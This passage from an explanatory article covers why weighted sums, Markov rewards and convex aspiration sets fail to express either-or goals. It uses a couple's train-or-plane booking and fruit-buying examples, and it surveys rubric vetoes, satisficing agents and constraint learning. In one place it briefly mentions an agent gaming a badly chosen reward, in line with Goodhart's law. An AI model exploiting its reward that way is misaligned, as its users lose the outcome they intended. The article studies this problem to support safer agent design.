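An objective has a positive covariance with the weighted sum if answers with higher sums also tend to score higher on that objective. Suppose a model produces only two kinds of answer. One is correct but long and confusing, and scores (1,0,0) for accuracy, brevity and clarity. The other is wrong but short and clear, and scores (0,1,1). With equal weights, the wrong answer gets ⅔ and the correct one ⅓, so accuracy has a negative covariance with the weighted sum, and training reduces accuracy. The weighted sum would rank a correct, short and clear answer, which scores (1,1,1), above both, but the model never produces one.

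The formula explains only some of the losses. On an instruction-following task, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42 percent of prompts, and helpfulness did decline. On the maths problems, the covariance for accuracy was almost never negative, yet accuracy still fell from its peak. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can also get stuck near answers that favour the easy objectives.

The alternatives have had mixed success. On the same Qwen2.5 model, Tchebycheff scoring ended with 44 percent accuracy, better than the weighted sum, but its answers were three to four times as long as those of Lu and Jiang's own method, which reached 42 percent. Their method is still a weighted sum, but it changes the weights during training, raising an objective's weight when its covariance gets too low. It didn't prevent the summaries from collapsing.

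Lu, Wang and colleagues also change the reward during training, increasing it when the model has just extended the front. They compared this with fixed weights in nine settings on maths problems. Average accuracy, length and clarity all improved in four of the nine, and accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +1.8 percentage points. Adjusting rewards this way seems to help somewhat, but the results aren't evidence that fixed weights had been missing a large part of the front.

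*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) proposes a more ambitious replacement, PAMA, which recalculates the weights at every step and aims to stop only when no small change would improve every objective at once. In the paper's tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, PAMA beat a fixed weighted sum on objectives such as positive sentiment and length. But in later tests, Lu, Wang and colleagues measured accuracies of 34 to 38 percent with PAMA, against 78 to 84 percent with fixed weights, and Lu and Jiang found that it failed to learn. Lu, Wang and colleagues rebuilt PAMA from its description because the code wasn't public, so some of the difference may come from their version.

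### Rubrics and vetoes

Weighted sums are also used to train language models on tasks with no single correct answer. A developer writes a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should do, and a second language model judges answers against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to compute the reward. The explicit method has the judge check each item separately, then multiplies each judgment by a weight and adds up the results. The implicit method gives the judge the whole checklist and asks for one overall score. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), adding or averaging is the default.

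When scores are added together, high scores on some criteria can make up for failing an essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot about sudden chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of five other things, such as a kind tone and a clear explanation of possible causes. An answer that does all five but doesn't mention the ambulance gets 10 points, while one that tells them to call an ambulance and does two of the other things gets 9, so training favours the more dangerous answer.

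If each item is pass or fail, a large enough weight solves this problem. With 11 points for the ambulance, an answer that leaves it out can get at most 10, while one that satisfies only that item gets 11. Partial marks bring the problem back. An answer that hints at an ambulance might earn 4.4 of those 11 points and, with full marks on everything else, total 14.4, which beats the answer that satisfies only the ambulance item.

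The weights may also not have the effect the developer expects. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* shows that items with equal weights can have unequal effects even when the judge can tell good answers from bad ones. If the judge scores polite answers 0.9 and rude ones 0.1, but correct answers 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4, politeness counts four times as much as correctness.

Engineers who design physical products have studied compensation too. In *Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design*, Scott and Antonsson extend the weighted sum to a family of scoring rules with an adjustable parameter. One rule of this general kind multiplies the scores instead of adding them. The town's pool and pitch then each score 0, because each gives one group nothing, while the hall scores 16.

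A veto rule goes further and gives no credit to an answer that fails an essential item. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) first calculates a weighted sum, then sets the reward to zero if any essential item scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential items earn only partial marks. It also gives zero to answers that get stuck repeating themselves or mix languages. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, one confirmed mistake from a list of pitfalls cancels the credit for everything else, including a correct final answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* considers a related approach that groups items and gives credit for a group only if the answer satisfies every item in the group.

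A veto on low scores works like the council's minimum of 3 for each group. The set of answers that pass is convex, but a weighted sum alone may select an answer outside it. The rule about partial marks makes the set of passing scores non-convex. With two essential items, scores of (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1) both pass, but the point halfway between them, (0.8, 0.8), gets zero. The passing scores form an L shape, like the garden described earlier. They are still in one piece, since (1, 1) connects the two arms, so even this rule doesn't describe an either-or goal.

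Vetoes can also slow learning. Many training methods generate several answers to the same prompt and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. If every answer fails an essential item, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, whereas a weighted sum would still reward the least bad answer. A veto also makes the judge's mistakes more damaging, because one wrong verdict on an essential item can reduce a good answer's reward to zero.

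## Can a reward function say "either of these, but no mixture"?

A reward function can express an either-or goal if it depends on enough of the past. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Markov rewards can't express some simple either-or goals, including the couple's wish to travel together.

This bears on the "reward hypothesis", which Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, put forward in 2004. He claimed that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas and recommends being open to other ways of describing an agent's goals.

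### A reward for the couple

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. One kind of task is a "set of acceptable policies". Alice sorts all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, into good and bad. A reward expresses her task if every good policy earns a higher expected total than every bad one. A stricter version, which Abel and colleagues treat as standard, also requires all good policies to earn the same expected total.

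Suppose a booking assistant buys a ticket for the first traveller and then one for the second. Let x₁ be 1 if the first traveller takes the train and 0 if they fly, and define x₂ the same way for the second. The pair (x₁, x₂) shows who takes the train, not how many tickets of each kind were bought, so (1,1) now means that both go by train, which suits the couple. The assistant's state includes whose ticket comes next, but not what it has already bought.

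Only the difference between the rewards for a train ticket and a plane ticket matters, so we can set the reward for a plane ticket to 0. Let r₁ be the reward for buying the first traveller a train ticket, and r₂ the reward for buying the second traveller one.

| First traveller | Second traveller | (x₁, x₂) | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train | train | (1,1) | r₁ + r₂ | yes |
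| plane | plane | (0,0) | 0 | yes |
| train | plane | (1,0) | r₁ | no |
| plane | train | (0,1) | r₂ | no |

The two acceptable policies must earn the same reward, so r₁ + r₂ = 0. The other two must earn less than 0, so r₁ and r₂ are both negative. But two negative numbers can't add up to 0, so no such reward function exists. Discounting later rewards doesn't change this, because it only rescales r₂.

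Letting the two good policies earn different totals doesn't help. Two train tickets must earn more than a train ticket followed by a plane ticket, so r₂ must be positive. But two plane tickets must also earn more than a plane ticket followed by a train ticket, which requires r₂ to be negative. A Markov reward can't meet both conditions because it has to give the second traveller's train ticket the same value whichever ticket was bought first.

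Abel and colleagues proved this for an agent that must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states, a pattern logicians call "exclusive or". Swapping the labels "train" and "plane" for one traveller turns this into the couple's problem. Abel and colleagues also showed that the result holds whatever discount the designer chooses and however actions lead from one state to the other.

### Settling for one of the two

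Alice could instead ask for only one of the two options. If r₁ and r₂ are both 1, the best policy sends both travellers by train, which the couple would accept. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can pick out any single deterministic policy this way.

A reward that leads to acceptable behaviour when the train has plenty of seats can make the assistant split the couple when the train is nearly full. For two train tickets to be the only best choice, r₁ and r₂ must both be positive, which makes two plane tickets the worst choice. If only one train seat is left, the assistant will therefore buy it and put the other traveller on a plane, even if the plane has room for both.

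Skalse and Abate prefer to judge a reward by how it ranks all policies, for a similar reason. In a complex environment, training rarely finds the best policy, so the agent's behavior also depends on how the reward ranks the others.

### Independent choices

Skalse and Abate also state exactly when a set of policies can be the complete set of best policies for some Markov reward. Each state must have a menu of permitted actions, and the set must contain exactly the policies that always pick from these menus. What the agent picks in one state can't restrict what it may pick in another. For the couple, both menus would have to include the train and the plane, so all four combinations would count as best.

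Their example of a task that fails the condition is "always go in the same direction". Abel and colleagues use the same example on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Always going left is acceptable, and so is always going right, up or down. Every square's menu must then include all four directions, so an agent that turns at every step would do just as well.

In a summary for DeepMind's website, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position doesn't show that.

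The menu condition applies when all the good policies must be equally good. Alice can express more tasks if the good policies only have to score higher than the bad ones. Suppose the couple no longer mind travelling apart, but they have a bicycle that can't go on the plane, so at least one of them must take the train. Three of the four policies are now good, and no Markov reward can make those three equally good without making the fourth just as good. But setting r₁ and r₂ to 1 ranks all three above the fourth, because the couple earn 2 if both take the train, 1 if only one does, and 0 if both fly.

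Even this looser version must pass a test from a proof by Abel and colleagues. If a Markov reward expresses a set of acceptable policies, we can get from any of them to any other by changing what the agent does in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. With the bicycle, the acceptable policies are connected in this way, like the campers' lakeshore, because we can go from (1,0) to (1,1) to (0,1). Without it, the couple's two acceptable policies differ in both bookings, and changing either booking alone separates the couple, so they fail the test.

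An either-or goal can pass this test if a single decision settles the outcome. Suppose the assistant chooses once among two train tickets, two plane tickets and one of each. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 then express the couple's goal exactly. The acceptable outcomes still have a gap between them, but a Markov reward can give the middle option the lowest score. The difficulty arises only when the goal links several decisions and the state at later decisions doesn't show what the agent did earlier.

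It is hard to tell how often this happens in practice. Abel and colleagues wrote an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. A smaller share of sets had one when the good policies differed more from each other, which fits the couple's case.

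However, people don't choose their goals at random. A set can also fail for a reason unrelated to gaps, for example because it requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. Having two acceptable policies isn't always a problem either. In a small grid world with a fire to avoid, the algorithm found a reward for a pair of very cautious policies, and an agent trained on that reward quickly learned one of them.

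### One threshold or several

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) asks what happens if policies only have to reach a threshold, and if Alice can use more than one reward. He represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later times counting for less. For the couple, the only coordinates we need are each traveller's probability of getting a train ticket, so the four fixed policies are the corners of a square.

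Miura proves that Alice can separate the good policies from the bad ones with one reward and one threshold exactly when their convex hulls don't meet. The threshold acts like a straight cut, and if all the good points are on one side and all the bad points are on the other, so are their hulls. The hull of the couple's good policies is the diagonal of the square from (0,0) to (1,1), and the hull of the bad ones is the other diagonal. They cross at (½,½), so no straight cut can separate the good policies from the bad ones.

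With several rewards, each with its own threshold, the condition is weaker. Alice can separate the policies exactly when no bad policy lies in the convex hull of the good ones. She can then use a different cut to remove each bad policy, even if the two hulls overlap. Neither (1,0) nor (0,1) is on the diagonal between the good policies, so two rewards are enough:

x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0

Together these require x₁ = x₂, which both good policies satisfy and both bad ones violate.

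Miura shows that this always works for deterministic policies, as long as no good policy behaves exactly like a bad one. Each deterministic policy is a corner of the set of points that the agent can reach, and a corner never lies between other points of the set. Alice never needs more rewards than there are bad policies, but there can be many bad policies, since even ten independent yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 policies in total.

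Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, likewise list constraints among the ways of describing goals that can express more than a Markov reward. Adding more rewards also lets Alice express more, because she generally can't combine them into one. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. It therefore can't reproduce a ranking by how many thresholds a policy meets, unless the thresholds make no difference.

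But the result for deterministic policies does not help the couple if the assistant can act at random. Suppose it tosses a separate coin for each traveller. Each then has a one-half chance of getting a train ticket, so x₁ = x₂ on average and the policy meets both thresholds, but it splits the couple half the time. More generally, if each traveller independently gets a train ticket with probability p, the policy still meets the thresholds, but the couple travel apart with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18 percent even at p = 0.9.

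More thresholds wouldn't help. The two separate tosses correspond to the point (½,½), halfway between the two good policies, so they meet any threshold on an average that both good policies meet. The couple would be happy with a single toss that decides both tickets, but its averages are also (½,½), so we can't tell it apart from two separate tosses from the averages alone.

This can matter even if nobody wants a random assistant. Some training methods, such as the one by Lu, Herman and Yu described in the previous section, add a bonus for randomness. Among policies with x₁ = x₂ that choose the tickets independently, two fair tosses are the most random, so such a bonus would favour them. Agents built to keep averages within a chosen region face the same difficulty.

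### Remembering the first ticket

The simplest remedy is to let the reward for the second ticket depend on the first. Suppose the assistant gets nothing for the first ticket, then 1 if the second ticket matches it and 0 if it doesn't. Both good policies earn 1 and both bad ones earn 0. One coin toss for both tickets also earns 1, while two separate tosses earn ½ on average. This reward therefore distinguishes between policies that thresholds on averages can't tell apart.

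Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain why memory makes such a difference. They start with a person's preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. If those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, we can give each history a value u and rank lotteries by their expected value. A suitable reward then always exists if it may depend on the whole history. At each step, it equals the resulting change in the history's value.

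The couple's goal fits this description. A history has value 1 if it ends with matching tickets and 0 otherwise. The first ticket doesn't change the value, and the second adds 1 if it matches, which is the reward above. So the couple's preferences are rational by the usual standard.

For a Markov reward to exist, Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of values, it says that for any first step t and any two continuations A and B,

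u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

Here γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1, so the first step may shrink or eliminate the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse their order.

The couple's preferences do reverse. Let A be a train ticket for the second traveller and B a plane ticket. If the first traveller has a train ticket, A is better, so u(A) − u(B) must be positive. If the first traveller has a plane ticket, B is better, so the same difference must be negative. Bowling and colleagues trace the exclusive-or example to a violation of this axiom.

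They also point to a way around it. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) expands the state to include the missing information. The booking assistant would have three states: no ticket bought, train ticket bought, and plane ticket bought. The menu for the first decision then includes both kinds of ticket, while the menu for the second includes only the kind already bought. This satisfies Skalse and Abate's condition, and the reward is Markov again because the current state contains all the information required to compute it.

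Abel and Ho explain that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, a family of efficient methods that find a good plan by working out each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Enlarging the state keeps the reward Markov, so the assistant can still use these methods.

The number of states needed depends on how much the agent has to remember. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards that depend on the whole history partly because the number of possible histories grows quickly. Twenty choices between train and plane produce more than a million. But most of the history may be irrelevant. If twenty friends all want to travel the same way, the assistant needs to remember only the first ticket. To make an agent always go in the same direction on a grid of 100 squares, we can add its first direction to the state. This takes 401 states instead of 100, one for the start and four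 for each square afterwards.

Engineers already add memory for other reasons. Early programs that learned to play Atari games received several successive frames at once, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Someone still has to know what to add, as with the extra feature in the first section that counted journeys separately. Logical task languages offer a more systematic way to specify what an agent should remember.

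### Rewards for whole answers

The proof about Markov rewards doesn't apply to a reward model that scores a language model's complete answer. Suppose a user is happy with British or American spelling but dislikes a mixture. A reward that scored each word in isolation couldn't express this, because "colour" would have to be good next to "centre" and bad next to "center", just as the second train ticket is good after one ticket and bad after another. A reward model that reads the whole answer can give high scores to both consistent versions and a low score to the mixture.

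A reward function that scores one word at a time can still penalise mixed spelling. A language model's state normally includes all the text so far, so the reward for the next word can depend on the spelling of earlier ones. Whether a reward model learns to do this depends, as with the 48-word answers, on what raters compare.

The restriction matters more for robots and other agents whose rewards come from people's judgements of long stretches of behaviour. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which compares 17 ways of specifying objectives, notes that many existing methods for learning rewards assume a Markov objective. Skalse and Abate make the same point and warn that models learned this way will often be wrong about what people want.

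Suppose the couple score each of the four possible trips, giving 1 for travelling together and 0 for travelling apart. A program then fits these scores with a reward that is the sum of a constant and a separate amount for each train ticket. The fit with the smallest squared error sets both amounts to 0 and predicts ½ for every trip. The learned reward therefore gives the assistant no reason to keep the couple together, even though their scores were clear. More scores of the same kind would lead to the same result.

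Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, drop the assumption that people judge each step independently. They train reward models on labels for whole trajectories and let the models learn which earlier events matter. In tests with simulated labels, agents trained with these models performed as well as, and sometimes better than, agents with direct access to the true rewards and hidden states. For the couple, such a model would only need to learn to track which ticket the assistant bought first.

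## What goes wrong when a goal is a convex region of average results?

An agent that must keep its average results inside a convex region can do so without ever producing an acceptable result. A convex region that includes two acceptable outcomes also includes every outcome on the line between them, including any unacceptable ones. Even if every point in the region is acceptable, individual results can fall outside it and be unacceptable while their average stays inside.

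### Aiming for a region instead of a maximum

An agent that maximises a badly chosen reward may find an extreme or absurd way of scoring well. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Dima and colleagues therefore design agents that don't maximise anything. The user chooses some metrics, such as the number of oranges bought and the money spent, and the agent only has to keep the expected totals of these metrics inside an aspiration set, the convex region described in the first section.

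SatisfIA, the project behind this work, gives the example of an AI system that manages the climate. The system would aim to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, rather than to maximise some complicated function of temperature and GDP.

A better-known alternative to maximising is satisficing, which means stopping once a score is good enough. A satisficer still treats more as better, so if it were told to buy at least ten pieces of fruit, it could buy a hundred every time. An aspiration to average exactly ten would rule this out. Usually many policies meet an aspiration, and Dima and colleagues want the agent to choose safer ones among them, such as those with fewer side effects.

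### How the agent stays on course

Suppose an assistant will visit two shops and can buy 0, 5 or 10 pieces of fruit at each. Its aspiration is an expected total between 9 and 11. It first works out its feasibility sets, the expected totals it can still reach from each point. At the start, it can reach any expected total from 0 to 20. If it buys 5 pieces at the first shop, it can reach any expected total from 5 to 15.

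At the first shop, the assistant then goes through four steps:

1. It picks a purchase by any rule it likes. Suppose it picks 0. It could then reach only 0 to 10, so the range from 9 to 11 no longer fits, and it slides the range down to 8 to 10.
2. It picks other purchases as counterweights. If it picks 10, it could reach 10 to 20, so it slides the range up to 10 to 12.
3. It chooses odds that bring the average of the two ranges back inside 9 to 11, while making its original pick as likely as possible. Here the odds are fifty-fifty.
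4. It draws one of the purchases, makes it, and remembers the matching range. If it bought nothing, it now needs an average of 8 to 10 from the second shop. If it bought 10, it needs 0 to 2.

If the assistant had started by picking 5, the range from 9 to 11 would have fit without any sliding, and it could have bought 5.

The outcome of an action may also depend on chance. If the second shop might be closed, the assistant sets one range for finding it open and another for finding it closed, and makes sure they average out correctly.

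With several metrics, the ranges become shapes, and feasibility sets can have very many corners. Dima and colleagues replace each feasibility set with a simpler shape inside it, called a reference simplex, which is a triangle for two metrics and a tetrahedron for three. Each corner of the simplex is the expected result of one reference policy. The agent moves the aspiration set into the simplex, shrinking the set if it is too big to fit.

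To find suitable reference policies, the agent tries directions one at a time until the simplex overlaps the aspiration set. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long this takes. In simulations with one to eight metrics, the average number of tries was always less than twice the number of metrics plus one.

The algorithm needs a model of the environment, but early experiments with a single metric suggest that an agent could learn the reference policies by reinforcement learning instead. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, a post from the same project, also sketches a hierarchical agent for complex tasks, in which a higher level would set subtasks for a lower one.

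### Where the algorithm needs convexity

The feasibility sets are automatically convex because the agent can choose at random, but the aspiration set is convex only because the algorithm requires it. The agent gives a copy of the aspiration set to each branch of the future and may end up at a different point of the set in each branch, so the overall average is sure to be in the set only if the set is convex.

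The couple who want to travel together would accept 2 train tickets or 0, but not 1. Suppose the assistant books the train when rain is forecast and the plane otherwise, and rain is forecast half the time. Either booking is acceptable, but the average number of train tickets is 1, which isn't in the acceptable set {0, 2}.

The couple would be happy with this plan, since they travel together whatever the weather. So it wouldn't be enough to allow aspiration sets with gaps, or unions of several sets, while still applying them to averages, because the agent would then have to reject this plan.

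### One ticket of each

For the couple, a convex aspiration set that includes both 0 and 2 must include everything between them. The assistant can only buy 0, 1 or 2 train tickets for two people, so the aspiration rules out nothing, and an assistant that always buys one ticket of each kind meets it.

The algorithm does not flag this problem as it runs. Suppose the assistant buys the first traveller a train ticket. The total can now be only 1 or 2, so the assistant shrinks its aspiration to the range from 1 to 2. A second train ticket would bring the total to 2, and a plane ticket would leave it at 1. Both totals are in the range, so whether the couple travel together depends on whatever rule the assistant uses to pick among permitted actions.

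### None or twenty

A convex aspiration can also go wrong when the person's acceptable set has no gaps. One of the examples in Dima and colleagues' paper is to buy ten oranges or apples, in any combination, for at most one euro each. If o, a and c are the oranges, the apples and the cost, the aspiration set is

o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, c ≤ o + a = 10

This is a good description of what the shopper would accept on a single trip, and it is convex. But the agent only has to satisfy it on average. Suppose it tosses a coin and buys either nothing or twenty apples at a euro each. On average it buys ten apples for ten euros, which meets the aspiration exactly, but it never buys ten apples on any one trip.

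The assistant with two shops can miss its target in a less extreme way. If it bought nothing at the first shop, it needs to buy an average of 8 to 10 pieces of fruit at the second. It may do this by buying 10 pieces with a probability of 60 percent and 5 otherwise, which averages 8 but misses the target whenever it buys 5.

Someone who shops every week and stores apples in a cellar might not mind, since the surpluses would make up for the shortages. We have only one climate, so one outcome can't make up for another. A system that made the planet either ten degrees warmer or eight degrees cooler, with equal probability, would cause one degree of warming on average.

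### Which safety criteria help?

Dima and colleagues suggest that users could also ask for a low variance, which measures how widely the totals spread around their average. The variance is the average of the squared total minus the square of the average total. Buying none or twenty with equal probability has a variance of ½·0 + ½·400 − 100 = 100, while always buying ten has a variance of 0. To calculate the variance in advance, the agent has to know how it will act later, so Dima and colleagues provide a version of the algorithm that calculates the probability of every action before choosing one.

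A rule that takes less computation is to prefer actions that barely move the aspiration. At the first shop, buying 5 doesn't move the range and buying 0 moves it by 1, so this rule favours buying 5.

Their other criteria limit spread less. One, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. The assistant will have three options at the second shop whatever it buys at the first, so all three first purchases score the same. Another criterion keeps the agent close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from people, which reduces spread only if the default policy itself has little spread. Dima and colleagues also see some value in choosing at random among adequate actions, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This may be sensible, but it can increase spread.

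None of this protects the couple. If the assistant tosses one coin for both tickets, the number of train tickets is 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. If it always splits them up, the number is always 1 and the variance is 0. Ranking options by low variance therefore puts splitting the couple above a coin toss they would accept, and level with always booking two train tickets, which also has a variance of 0.

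A different metric does solve the problem. Dima and colleagues point out that a metric can record whether an event happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The expected total is then the probability of the event. For the couple, the metric could be 1 if they travel together, and the aspiration could be the range from 0.99 to 1. The shopper's metric could be 1 if the assistant comes home with nine to eleven pieces of fruit. The aspiration set is still convex, but it is now a set of probabilities, so the set of acceptable outcomes can have any shape. The user has to know which outcomes are acceptable, and the agent's model has to track whatever determines whether the event happened.

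### Valuing each run or valuing the average

These examples turn on the choice, mentioned in the first section, between averaging results before valuing them and valuing each result before averaging. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, write the two methods as

- scalarised expected returns: u(E[G])
- expected scalarised returns: E[u(G)]

G is the list of totals from one run, E is the average over runs, and u is the person's utility, which turns a list of totals into a single value. If u is a weighted sum, the average utility of the runs, E[u(G)], equals the utility of the average totals, u(E[G]), because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Otherwise, the two measures can favour different policies.

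Let u be 1 if a result is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. Then E[u(G)] is the probability that a run ends with an acceptable result. An aspiration-based agent instead checks whether the average result lies in its region. The table compares the two criteria for the couple, with a region from 0 to 2 train tickets, and for a shopper who wants exactly ten pieces of fruit.

| Policy | Average result | Is the average in the region? | Chance that a run is acceptable |
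|---|---|---|---|
| Both by train | 2 train tickets | yes | 100% |
| One coin toss for both travellers | 1 train ticket | yes | 100% |
| A separate toss for each traveller | 1 train ticket | yes | 50% |
| One ticket of each kind | 1 train ticket | yes | 0% |
| Ten pieces of fruit every time | 10 pieces | yes | 100% |
| None or twenty, with equal chance | 10 pieces | yes | 0% |
| Ten on 90% of trips, nine on the rest | 9.9 pieces | no | 90% |

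The last row shows that checking the average can be too strict as well as too lenient. The check rejects a policy that is nearly always right and accepts one that is never right.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has an example in which one policy averages 50 percent more than another on each of two objectives, but every run of it is worth nothing to the user. This could happen if each run scored well on one objective and zero on the other, and the user valued a run by multiplying its two scores.

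Averaging outcomes before valuing them suits some goals. Mertens and colleagues describe a company that edits large numbers of videos every day and cares about average power use, speed and delay. For an either-or goal about single outcomes, like the couple's, the right method is to value each outcome before averaging. This takes more work because the agent generally has to remember what it has accumulated so far, as the booking assistant had to remember the first ticket.

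What counts as a run also matters. Suppose the assistant books two trips for the couple in one run and ends with two train tickets and two plane tickets. They may have gone together by train once and together by plane once, or travelled apart both times. The totals are the same, so even a utility applied to each run's totals gives both cases the same value, and the assistant has to value each trip separately to distinguish them.

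Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can involve several timescales. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three toxic tasks for 30 days. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker would receive an average dose of 17.5 a day, which is below the 25 at which the worker's daily safety score falls to half. But an employer who looked only at daily doses would miss that 30 such days add up to 525, which is above the 400 at which the monthly score falls to half. They say that existing methods each deal with one timescale, and that nobody has yet optimised for several together.

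### Training an agent to reach a region

Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, showed how an agent without a model of its environment can learn to bring its average results into a convex region. Earlier methods could only limit each measurement separately, but theirs can handle any convex region, so a designer can require a robot to keep its risk of hitting a rock below some level and to spread its visits evenly over a map.

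The method works like a game between two players. One player picks weights that penalise the agent for the direction in which its average result currently misses the region. The other uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. After many rounds, the agent has a collection of policies whose results, averaged across the collection, are in the region or as close to it as possible. At the start of each run, the agent draws one policy from the collection and follows it to the end.

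If the target is an average of ten pieces of fruit and the limit is twenty, this method produces the coin toss between none and twenty. The weights penalise each piece of fruit when the average is above ten, which makes buying none the best policy, and reward each piece when the average is below ten, which makes buying twenty the best policy. If the learning works perfectly, the collection will consist almost entirely of policies that buy none and policies that buy twenty.

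The same process would work better for the couple. If the target were an average of one train ticket, it would alternate between two train tickets and two plane tickets, so they would always travel together. As with the weighted sums earlier, a linear reward pushes the agent to the extremes, which helps people who want to avoid the middle, like the couple, but hurts those who want it.

The method comes from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1956. An agent and an opponent play the same game repeatedly, and each round produces a list of numbers. A set is approachable if the agent can make its average result converge to the set whatever the opponent does. Paxton (2026) explains in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* that the distance between the average result and an approachable convex set shrinks in proportion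 to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Getting ten times closer therefore takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

A convex set is approachable if an agent told in advance how often the opponent will make each move could always find a response with an expected result in the set. The agent doesn't need this information in the real game. Bernstein and Shimkin (2013), in *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms*, note that a non-convex set must also pass this test to be approachable, but that passing guarantees only that its convex hull is approachable.

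A small game shows the difference. The numbers are the results of one round:

| | Opponent plays low | Opponent plays high |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 0 | 4 |
| Agent plays B | 3 | 5 |

Suppose the agent's user would accept a long-run average of 2 or 4, but not 3. If the opponent plays high with a known probability q, A averages 4q and B averages 3 + 2q. When q is at most ½, some mixture of A and B averages 2, and when q is at least ½, some mixture averages 4. The set {2, 4} therefore passes the test.

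But the opponent can adapt by playing low whenever the average so far is above 3, and high otherwise. Low never gives more than 3 and high never gives less than 4, so the average converges to 3, in the middle of the gap. The agent can only guarantee that the average ends up between 2 and 4, by playing A whenever the average is above 4 and B whenever it is below 2. So even though the user's either-or goal is about averages, the agent can guarantee only its convex hull.

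A set with a gap can still be approachable. *Approachability with Constraints* (2017) cites proofs that every approachable set contains a "B-set", named after Blackwell. When the agent's average is outside a B-set, the agent can steer it towards the nearest point of the set, whatever the opponent does. If two train tickets are always available, the single point (2,0) is a B-set. The set containing (2,0) and (0,2) is then approachable, because the agent can aim for (2,0) and never use the other option.

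According to *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013), checking whether a set is approachable is NP-hard even when the set is convex, and even when it is a single point, so no known method is fast for all large games.

### Learning the region from safe behaviour

Sometimes the agent has to infer the region because nobody specifies it. Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), treats the convex hull of safe demonstrations as safe. Their proof that the hull is safe assumes that every cost is linear in the measured features and that each limit applies to an expected total.

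A learned reward can be unsafe, which is a reason to learn constraints instead. Suppose a delivery robot is allowed to take a shortcut across a lawn on at most 30 percent of its trips, and a demonstrator crosses on exactly 30 percent. Any reward that makes this behaviour optimal must make crossing and going round equally good, so crossing on every trip is also optimal. The 30 percent rule can be expressed as a limit on the average but not as a single reward.

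In the driving simulation, CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to drive both well and safely. It also stayed safe when Lindner and colleagues trained it among very defensive drivers and then tested it among very aggressive ones. Policies that simply copied the demonstrations became unsafe in that test.

The method can fail when demonstrators split between two ways of doing something. Suppose half of them pass a parked lorry two metres to the left of its centre and half two metres to the right. If the car's sideways position is the only feature, the demonstrations are at −2 and +2, and their convex hull includes 0, where the car hits the lorry.

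The couple's tickets in the first section had the same problem. A policy that always drives into the lorry has the same average position as one that goes left half the time and right half the time, so CoCoRL counts it as safe. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a collision isn't a linear function of position.

Adding a feature that counts crashes solves this problem, just as an extra feature did for the couple. Lindner and colleagues' driving simulation already had features for crashing and leaving the road. Their agent learned from left and right turns and then drove straight on, a middle option that was acceptable. The experiment is good evidence that CoCoRL can generalise from one task to another, but it didn't test a case where the features miss a gap between acceptable outcomes.

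Lindner and colleagues note that assuming linear costs loses no generality in an environment with finitely many states and actions, because the features can be how often the agent takes each action in each state. Whether this ensures that the couple travel together depends on what the state includes. If the state shows only whose ticket comes next, the hull of the two good policies includes one that tosses a separate coin for each traveller. If the state also shows which ticket the assistant bought first, the features include how often it buys a plane ticket after a train ticket, or the reverse. This never happens in either demonstration, so it never happens under any policy in the hull, and the couple always travel together.

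## What happens when acceptable behaviours are averaged?

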